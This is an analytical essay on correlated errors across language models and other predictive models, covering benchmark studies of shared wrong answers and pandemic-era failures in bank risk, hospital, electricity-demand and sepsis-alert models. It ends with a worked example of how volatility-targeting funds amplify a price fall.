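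Error correlation depends on whether each model is wrong, not on which wrong answer it gives. The two models here are each wrong on 40% of questions, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 16%. They are both wrong on 30%, which gives an error correlation of (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.24, or 0.58.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, combine the two ideas. They take the questions on which at least one model is wrong and ask how often both give the same wrong answer. That share is the product of two others:

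(both wrong, if at least one is) × (same wrong answer, if both are wrong) = 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5

For independent models with the same error rates and random wrong answers, the product would be 25% × 33%, or 8%.

When both models are wrong on a question, the second is useless as a backup, even if their answers differ. If they also give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error, and a vote favours it. The share of these shared errors on which the models give the same answer can mislead on its own, because it would be 100% for two models that were both wrong on only one question in a thousand and happened to match on it.

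Goel and colleagues' measure compares how often models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would. In the example, independent models would agree on 41% of questions and these models agree on 70%, so the score is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 0.49. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a model that narrowly prefers A counts as similar to one that narrowly prefers B.

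### Results on exam questions

The largest study is Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the other, Helm, run by Stanford University. They then estimated how much wrong-answer agreement rises when two models have something in common:

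| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average wrong-answer agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33% |
| Increase if both come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5 points | 14 points |

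The chance level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. On Helm, being accurate mattered much more for agreement than coming from the same company. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get two models with unusually similar mistakes.

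Some similarities would be hard for a buyer to foresee. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because any oddity in a human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction.

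Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the result shows that rankings can vary little even when 20 firms choose their models separately.

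Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding, though less strongly than a separate set of data would, because both studies used the same leaderboard. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using an alternative to the transformer design did not seem enough to remove it.

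Similar mistakes also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. When Goel and colleagues asked models to grade other models' written answers without an answer key, the graders favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

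Exam questions have fixed answers, so neither study covers concept shift. If a shock changed the right answers to the first five questions in the example, and the models could not look up the new answers, all five would become shared mistakes. Plain agreement is a poor measure of shared error in calm times, but it shows which questions two models would both get wrong after such a shock.

### Other explanations for matching mistakes

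Two models can make the same mistake without having learned it from the same source. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and it attributes many of these errors to attractive wrong options. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer.

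Tieman and Markou account for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose by checking how often all the other models in their study chose the same wrong answer to each question. They count a pair as unusually similar only if it matches more often than that. This correction may remove too much. If all the models tend to choose a wrong answer because they learned from the same web pages, the correction attributes their agreement to the question instead of to those pages.

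Faulty answer keys alone could also make accurate models look more alike, which is the trend that both leaderboard studies report. When a key marks a wrong answer as correct, two models that both give the true answer are marked wrong for the same answer. Suppose this fault affects 2% of four-option questions, and the two models make independent, random errors. If each model is really right 70% of the time, they agree on 38% of the questions that both are marked wrong on, not far above the 33% expected by chance. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 68%.

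*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. Faulty answer keys do not seem to be the main cause here. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

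Hard questions also make models fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for hand-written programs. Kohli (2026) tried to account for this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by using questions that had each been answered by 100 people. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer as correct and used disagreement among the people to measure difficulty.

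Nine models from seven families were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent models. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. On one of the three datasets, the models' majority vote was right 72% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Question difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of questions, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent models.

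Questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models, so this test can't rule out difficulty as an explanation. The majority answer is also debatable where people were closely divided. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

The format of a test can also affect whether models make the same mistakes. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letters. Most of the pattern came from one small model, so this preference is unlikely to explain the high agreement across hundreds of models.

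A faulty answer key makes models appear to fail when they haven't. Tempting options and hard questions cause real failures, which someone who relies on the models might not prevent by switching to a supplier with different training data.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is closer to what a model must do in a crisis, because nobody knows the answer yet. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs and averaged 0.77.

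The questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78. The check would miss answers that only one or two of the models had seen, but the leaks it does detect do not explain the result.

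The measure itself is a bigger problem. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, which makes them correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two computers pick forecasts at random between 0% and 100%, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each random forecast a variance of 0.083, so the correlation between the computers' errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

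That is almost as high as Spiro's 0.77. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from a separate 2014 study by Mannes and colleagues. A fair comparison would use the same questions and the same measure for both. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a common mistake.

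The sample covers years that included a pandemic and a major war, but Spiro questioned the models in 2025, so the results can't show what such models would have forecast as those events began. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also date from 2024 and are several generations old.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts. Grok 4 differed more, as did a model the researchers had trained for forecasting. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but the best combination of five forecasts included it. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less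 than 0.1 points.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found even closer agreement on 104 football matches. Seven models' probabilities for a win, draw or loss had an average correlation of 0.94. Averaging the seven forecasts improved on a typical model's score by only about 1%.

Both studies measured how similar the models' forecasts were, not how similar their errors were. Similar forecasts can simply be good ones, since good forecasters should agree that a strong team will probably beat a weak one. But if seven models all give a shock a 3% chance and it happens, all seven have misled their users in the same way, and trading systems that rely on them may all hold the wrong positions. Forecasts of football matches and routine political questions don't show how often that would happen.

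### When every model is wrong

For a group that relies on several models, the worst case is a question that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with models that were current in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Task | Models | Questions | Average error correlation | Every model wrong |
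|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 0.53 | 5.2% |
| Difficult programming | 18 | 63 | 0.27 | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0.25 | 0% |

Programming and science have almost the same error correlation, but all the models failed together on 5 of the 63 programming problems and on none of the science questions. The groups differ in size and the counts are small, but the result fits the earlier arithmetic, which showed that pairwise correlations do not determine how often the whole group fails. In mathematics, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, but the actual figure was about 2.5 times as high.

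Chen then took 79 of the science questions and removed the answer options. With the options, at least one model had been right on every question. Without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79. One likely reason is that when dozens of models choose from a short list, one of them will usually hit the right answer by luck. Leaderboards of multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how often every model fails in ordinary use, where there is usually no list to choose from. (Five language models graded the written answers, so mistakes that the graders shared could have affected the count.)

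A shock that brought harder questions, or changed the answers, could make such total failures much more common.

### Choosing models that fail differently

One way to look for variety is to choose models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. They study how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept one is

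p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 4.2% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that overlap to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. They used the models' written answers and also trained simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice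 of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

The same study includes a test that needs no answer key, which could be useful in a crisis when nobody knows the right answers. The researchers gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But the test misses consistent mistakes. After the start of the pandemic, an outdated model would accept that patients with a fever and a cough rarely need a bed and reject the opposite claim, so it would pass.

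Tieman and Markou looked for variety in the way models write. They compared 38 models from 20 providers, using up to 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured the difference between two models in four steps:

1. They compressed one answer from each model separately, as a program does when it makes a zip file, and then compressed the two answers joined together. If the answers have a lot of structure in common, the joined text compresses well. For example, if the answers take up 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,900 together, the distance between them is (1,900 − 1,000) / 1,200, or 0.75. For identical answers it would be close to zero.
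2. They shuffled the bytes in each answer at random and measured the distance again. Shuffling keeps an answer's length and characters but destroys their order.
3. They removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled answers predicted. This left the difference in how the two models put their text together.
4. They averaged the result over all 100 prompts.

The researchers then gave the same models ten sets of test questions and checked whether pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. They controlled for the models' accuracy and for how much their answers differed in meaning. The average correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, and it was negative on all ten tests. With better measures of meaning, it weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. Even a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Differences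 in meaning alone, with accuracy held constant, barely predicted shared wrong answers.

A weak relationship between pairs can still help in choosing a group. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models for variety in writing and compared the 200 most varied with other groups of similar accuracy. Under majority voting, the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from the other groups. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 per 100 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. All five models were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 in the varied groups, so most of the gain came from preventing a shared mistake from winning the vote.

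The method needs no answer key for the task, so an organisation could use it before a shock to choose a more varied group of models. Encouragingly, a measure taken from casual writing predicted mistakes on mathematics and science tests. But all ten tests had fixed answers, and five models can write very differently while relying on the same outdated fact.

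## What the pandemic and recent wars did to models in use

The Covid-19 pandemic changed conditions for many models in use within a few weeks. Testing whether separately built models failed together requires counting the models that kept working as well as those that failed. Studies of bank trading, surgical patients and electricity demand come closest to this, because each covers several models under the same shock. A study of one sepsis model at 24 hospitals shows how a single product behaved in different places. Many other accounts describe problems but don't include the number of models that had no problems.

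### Bank risk models in March 2020

Every day, large banks estimate their *value at risk*, a one-day trading loss that they should exceed on only about one day in a hundred. US banks can build their own models for this, and regulators test the models by counting *breaches*, the days when the loss was larger than the estimate. This is a rare case of many separate models doing the same job under one definition of failure.

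*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a Federal Reserve study, covers 25 banks, including nine that the Federal Reserve classes as systemically important. The first quarter of 2020 had 62 trading days, so accurate models at those nine banks would have produced five or six breaches in total. They produced 57, or 6.3 per bank. Breaches became common at the start of March and remained so until almost the end of the month. If nearly all 57 fell in the 16 trading days from 6 to 27 March, a bank's average chance of a breach on a given day rose from about 1% to nearly 40%. The published totals don't show how evenly the breaches were spread across the nine banks, so some may have had few.

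Losses on credit, such as corporate bonds, contributed to 50 of the 57 breaches, and losses on interest rates to 32, so no single market explains them all. The S&P 500 share index fell 12% on its worst day in 2020, compared with 6% on a one-in-a-hundred day in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Comparing a worst day with a one-in-a-hundred day makes 2020 look somewhat more extreme than it was. Some moves also far exceeded those in regulators' stress tests. The extra interest on highly rated five-year municipal bonds rose by 2.15 percentage points, compared with 0.28 in the harshest scenario the Federal Reserve had published that February.

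Would better models have coped? Abboud and colleagues tested several standard ones on simple portfolios. *Historical simulation* takes its estimate from the spread of past daily returns, while a *GARCH* model raises its estimate quickly when the market becomes volatile. An accurate model would have had no breaches or one in the quarter:

| Model | Shares | US government bonds | Corporate bonds | Equal mix of the three |
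|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| GARCH, updated daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, settings fixed in 2019 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GARCH, settings fixed in 2019 and data a week old | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Abboud and colleagues conclude that unusual markets caused the breaches more than faulty models did. That is a fair judgement of each bank, but it is bad news for the group, because replacing one bank's model with another standard model would not have prevented the joint failure. A bank's holdings mattered at least as much as its model. Under the best model, breaches ranged from one for government bonds to six for the mixed portfolio. The mixed portfolio probably did worst because its assets usually offset each other, so the model predicted small losses, but in March they sometimes fell together.

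The study also found a possible concept shift. In the GARCH model, the effect of a recent surprise on the next day's expected volatility rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during March, so a model still using the old value would have understated the risk. Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference could be due to chance.

Banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models are statistical, and few people would call them AI, but they are relevant because each bank builds its own and fits it to past markets, as a team using machine learning would. The models may be less varied than their number suggests. Zanders' *Challenges with VaR models in a turbulent market*, a consultancy's account, describes historical simulation as the typical choice and notes that it can be slow to react. The models therefore provide strong evidence that separately built models can fail together, but weaker evidence on whether very different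 models would.

The breaches subsided within about four weeks, as markets calmed and the models took in the new data. The study doesn't separate the two effects. A breach is measured on the positions a bank held the day before, and the banks' trading stayed profitable overall because traders earned more on new positions than they lost on the old ones. Regulators first blocked an automatic rise of about $3.3 billion in capital requirements, then removed the breaches of 6 to 27 March from the banks' records.

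The after-effects on the models lasted much longer. *The long-term effect of Covid-19 on market risk capital* reports that JP Morgan's capital charge based on ordinary value at risk rose by 377% in the first half of 2020. It forecasts that such charges would stay high at most banks for at least a year, until the shock began to drop out of the data. Models that had been too optimistic in early March could therefore be too cautious for months afterwards.

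### Banks' machine-learning models

Evidence on machine learning in banks is broader but much less exact. In August 2020 the Bank of England asked 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets, how the pandemic had affected their models. Nine reported worse performance, according to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), which suggests that rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays were the likely cause.

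Bholat and colleagues do not explain why the other 17 banks reported no harm. Some may have used machine learning mainly for tasks that the pandemic hardly changed. Others may have had poor forecasts without yet knowing it. A borrower on a payment holiday cannot miss a payment, so a credit model that underestimated defaults could still look accurate in August. The government also fully guaranteed "Bounce Back" loans to small businesses, and banks made those loans without assessing whether the borrower could repay, so they had no credit forecasts for them.

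The 35% figure could also overstate the damage. The survey counted banks rather than models, so a bank with twenty models might have reported harm because of one. It recorded only whether the effect was small or large, and the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) warns that the answers do not show how much the problems affected banks' business. The survey also did not measure how many banks notice worse performance in an ordinary half-year. I would treat the result as evidence that the problem was common, not as an estimate of how many models failed.

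Recovery required people to recalibrate the banks' machine-learning and traditional models, but the survey doesn't record how long that took. The pandemic also made smaller banks rely more on outside suppliers for data, infrastructure and ready-made models. If several of them chose the same suppliers, this may have made their systems more alike going into the next shock.

### 269 models from one hospital

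*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) compares different algorithms more directly, using data from a hospital in Munich. The researchers trained 269 models on 102,666 operations from 2014 to 2019 to predict which surgical patients would die in hospital. They then tested every model on patients from January to March 2020 and on patients from the first pandemic wave in April and May. The tests used past records, so no doctor relied on the predictions.

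The *ranking score* (AUROC) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The *precision-recall score* (AUPR) reflects the share of patients marked as high-risk who die and the share of deaths the model catches. Guessing would score about 0.01 on this score, because only 1% of patients died.

| Type of model | Number | Ranking score, before | Ranking score, first wave | Precision-recall, before | Precision-recall, first wave |
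|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient boosting | 32 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| XGBoost (a faster form of boosting) | 198 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Neural network | 22 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Combinations of the above | 14 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Every type of model became worse, and the ranking scores fell by similar amounts, even though the models relied on different information. Only eight inputs were among the 100 most important for the best model of each of the six types. Different inputs were evidently not enough to protect the models when the pandemic changed so many inputs at once. The hospital had postponed planned operations, and the patients who still came were older and sicker.

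But the 269 models' results are not independent evidence, because all the models learned from the same hospital's records and the first-wave test contained only 22 deaths. A few unusual deaths could have lowered every model's score, regardless of how the pandemic affected surgery in general. The scores also don't show whether the models missed the same patients.

Kagerbauer and colleagues tried three ways to make models more robust in advance. They gave older records less weight, trained only on the last six months of 2019, and rescaled the numerical inputs. None of these methods added any information about a pandemic, and none prevented the decline.

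The same research group had already followed two types of model through later stages of the pandemic. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* compares models trained only on data from before the pandemic with models whose training data also included the first wave. These are their ranking scores:

| | Before the pandemic | First wave | June–September 2020 | October 2020–May 2021 |
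|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, old data only | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost, first wave added | – | – | 0.907 | 0.942 |
| Neural network, old data only | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| Neural network, first wave added | – | – | 0.747 | 0.912 |

The old XGBoost model improved over the summer and had almost fully recovered by the winter without retraining, because planned operations had resumed and the patients again resembled those in its training data. The old neural network took longer to recover. In the summer, both retrained models did worse than the old ones. The researchers concluded that hospitals should avoid retraining too early and might run the old and new models side by side for a while.

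That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the retrained models' data, which seems too little to harm performance so much. The retrained neural network also scored just 0.877 on held-out patients from its own training period, so it may simply have been a worse model. Its summer score of 0.747 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.89.

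The study also reports results for Duckworth and colleagues' model, the real counterpart of the ten hospitals' admissions models. After the pandemic began, the model's ranking score fell but its precision-recall score rose. The precision-recall score rose because a larger share of emergency patients needed admission, which makes a high score easier to achieve, and not because the model's forecasts were better. A hospital that monitored only that score could have wrongly concluded that its model had improved.

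### Electricity demand in lockdown

Electricity companies forecast demand every day and learn the actual demand within hours, so their forecasting errors are easy to track. When offices and factories closed in March 2020, demand fell sharply in many countries at almost the same time.

The main French supplier, EDF, forecasts demand from the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. Its usual type of model had an error of about 1% before the lockdown and about 5% in the first few weeks, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand, as Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, report. They then tested alternatives on the same period. At first, all the ordinary and adaptive models predicted too much demand, so these were common-mode failures in the strict sense. The average errors were:

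| Model | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 1.4% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Slowly adapting model | 1.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| The same, told that conditions had changed | – | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Usual model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.3% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Weighted mix without the Saturday model | 1.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Weighted mix with the Saturday model | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

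The slowly adapting model updated after every new observation, but it gave data from years ago as much weight as the previous day's, so a few weeks of lockdown barely changed it. Its error fell by two percentage points once the researchers adjusted it to allow for a possible break in the old relation on 16 March. They could make this adjustment without new data about the lockdown because they knew that the country had closed.

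The Saturday model was the least accurate in the first month, yet adding it to the others reduced the error of the combined forecast from 3.0% to 2.5%. It predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so the errors partly cancelled. Anyone choosing models by their record before March would have excluded it. By the second month, the other models had adapted and it no longer helped.

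Data from Italy improved forecasts of French electricity demand for a few days. Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues adjusted the French model by the change they saw in Italian demand. On the first two days, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the usual model. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and by the second month the adjusted model's error was about twice the usual model's. The adjustment would not have been possible if the shock had reached both countries on the same day.

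In New York City, Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, tested three different types of machine-learning model:

| Model | January to 21 March | Lockdown, to 30 June | Lockdown, after retraining | Lockdown, with mobility data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Random forest | 2.8% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
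| Support vector machine | 4.5% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 6.8% |

The three models' errors rose by 5.5, 5.4 and 6.3 percentage points. Such similar increases suggest that the lockdown added a shared error to each model's own. Retraining on new observations made almost no difference. Mobile-phone data on people's movements reduced the errors by two to four percentage points, because they indicated how far the city had closed. The French models that recovered without such data had revised their estimates throughout the lockdown, and the best of them gave far more weight to recent days. The New York retraining may have been too light to do the same.

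These were researchers' experiments, and the forecasts that grid operators published at the time varied more. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compared operators' forecasts for April 2019 and April 2020. California's went from 1.3% too high on average to 5.4% too high, even though staff had had a month to adjust them. Germany's went from 3.5% too low to 2.5% too high. Germany's average error became slightly smaller, but its forecasts shifted more relative to demand, by 6.0 percentage points compared with 4.1 in California. The German forecasts had been too low in 2019, which happened to offset more than half of the shift.

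PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, already used a mix of forecasting methods, as engineers recommend. Its forecast drew on three neural networks, a method that looks for similar past days, and a statistical regression, some from its own staff and some from an outside vendor. The forecast error still rose to about 3%, according to an article by Dylan Brewer for the International Association for Energy Economics, and had not improved by the first week of April. March 2020 was PJM's fourth-worst month for forecast error in six years, behind three months that were more ordinary. Brewer had only the published forecast, and so could not tell whether all five methods failed or some did better than others.

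Demand forecasts by New York's grid operator recovered faster. In the IAEE Energy Forum (2020), David Benatia reports that errors were larger for two to three weeks, until the models had learned the new pattern with the help of manual adjustments. The recovery is clearer for the state as a whole than for New York City. In the third week of lockdown, the typical statewide error was 579 megawatts, below the long-run figure of 666, which also includes difficult summer days. The city's typical error was 315 megawatts, still twice the usual 155.

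Adaptive models have since done well in a wider test. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes how the type of model that recovered fastest in France won a contest to forecast demand in an undisclosed place of about a million people after the break of March 2020.

These forecast errors caused no blackouts in the regions studied. Grid operators such as PJM and its neighbour MISO admitted to larger errors but reported no effect on reliability, according to E&E News' *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*. One reason is that the forecasts were too high. An operator that overestimates demand pays for power stations it doesn't need, which is wasteful but usually leaves plenty of supply. If a shock had raised demand everywhere and the models had missed it, the operators would all have been short of power at once.

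### One sepsis model at 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a company that supplies hospitals with software for patient records, also sells a model that alerts staff when a patient may be developing it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts at hospitals in four health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day. They lined up the records by the week in which each hospital system saw its first Covid-19 case:

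| Weeks after first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, as the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Cancelled operations explain part of the change. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share only to 14%. About 400 additional alerts a day account for the rest of the rise to 21%.

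Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show whether it failed. The remaining patients were sicker, and more than a quarter of those hospitalised with Covid-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Many of the new alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. They could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, and Covid-19 is viral. Staff also had less time to answer each alert.

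The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals after the pandemic began, while smaller ones varied more. Chance has a larger effect where there are few patients, and some small hospitals may have received few Covid-19 cases. Results therefore differed between hospitals even though they all used the same model. The study can't show whether 24 separately built models would have varied more, because it covered only one.

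One of the four systems, the University of Michigan, paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. This was between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient entered hospital. The study gives no recovery time for the other three systems. Its records stop on 25 April, when the share of patients with an alert was still 23%. Pausing the alerts could limit the harm but did not fix the underlying problem, because it also removed any correct warnings.

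### Retail, payments and war

In May 2020, *MIT Technology Review* reported that sudden changes in what people bought had disrupted models for managing stock, detecting fraud and choosing advertisements, and that staff had to correct some of them. Such accounts make it likely that the problem reached many industries, but they can't show how common it was. Journalists have little reason to report on a stock-control model that kept working, and a fraud model can miss fraud for weeks before a customer complains.

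FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* reports that banks' value-at-risk models performed poorly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that European banks with large holdings of derivatives linked to Russia risked breaches and higher capital requirements. Zanders lists the war with Covid-19 and the inflation of 2022 as events that exposed how slowly historical simulation responds. Neither account gives a recovery time or counts the banks that had breaches, as the Federal Reserve did for March 2020. The danger seems to have depended heavily on what each bank held, so a bank with no Russian business might have had few breaches even with the same kind of model. The invasion therefore looks like a less widely shared shock than the pandemic.

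In the 2026 war with Iran, the clearest damage to AI systems was physical. Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates made services unavailable, but this did not show whether the models running there could still predict well. Restoring the services meant repairing buildings and moving work to other regions, and retraining the models would not have helped.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, would be a much better test of prediction, because models of fuel prices, delivery times and shipping routes were all trained on data from years when tankers could pass through. A useful study would compare forecasts from many companies' models, made just before and after the closure, with what happened. It would also record how often staff overruled the models, since a company can adapt well to a crisis by ignoring its software. Without such a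 comparison, claims that AI helped shipping adapt can't establish how well the models predicted. If a tool found one company a new route, that is evidence that it was useful there, but not that most tools kept working, or that they would have done so without people supplying the information that the strait had closed.

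## When models' reactions make the shock worse

In a financial market, a model that sells when the price falls pushes the price lower, and other models then respond to the lower price. Together, the models can turn a small fall into a large one, even if each measures risk accurately and follows a rule that makes sense for its owner. By contrast, a wrong forecast of electricity demand does not change how much electricity people use.

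### The selling loop

Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same shares. Each follows a *volatility target*: the value of its shares, multiplied by their daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), must not exceed $1 million. At a volatility of 1%, the rule allows exactly $100 million. Every evening the funds update their estimate of volatility with a standard formula:

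new volatility² = 0.94 × old volatility² + 0.06 × (today's price change)²

One day, bad news lowers the price by 4%. The new volatility estimate is the square root of 0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 4², or 1.38%, so the rule now allows each fund only $72.5 million of shares. After the fall, each fund's shares are worth $96 million, so it sells $23.5 million of them. If every $100 million of selling lowers the price by 1%, the ten funds push it down by another 2.3%. This raises measured volatility again, so the funds sell more.

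| | One fund | Ten funds | Ten funds, few buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall caused by the news | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Fall caused by the first round of selling | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| Fall caused by the second round | none | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Total fall | 4.2% | 6.4% | 10.8% |

A fund that tested its rule alone would conclude that its own selling hardly matters. In the last column, half the usual buyers have left, so every $100 million of selling lowers the price by 2%. That nearly triples the damage from the selling, from 2.4 percentage points to 6.8.

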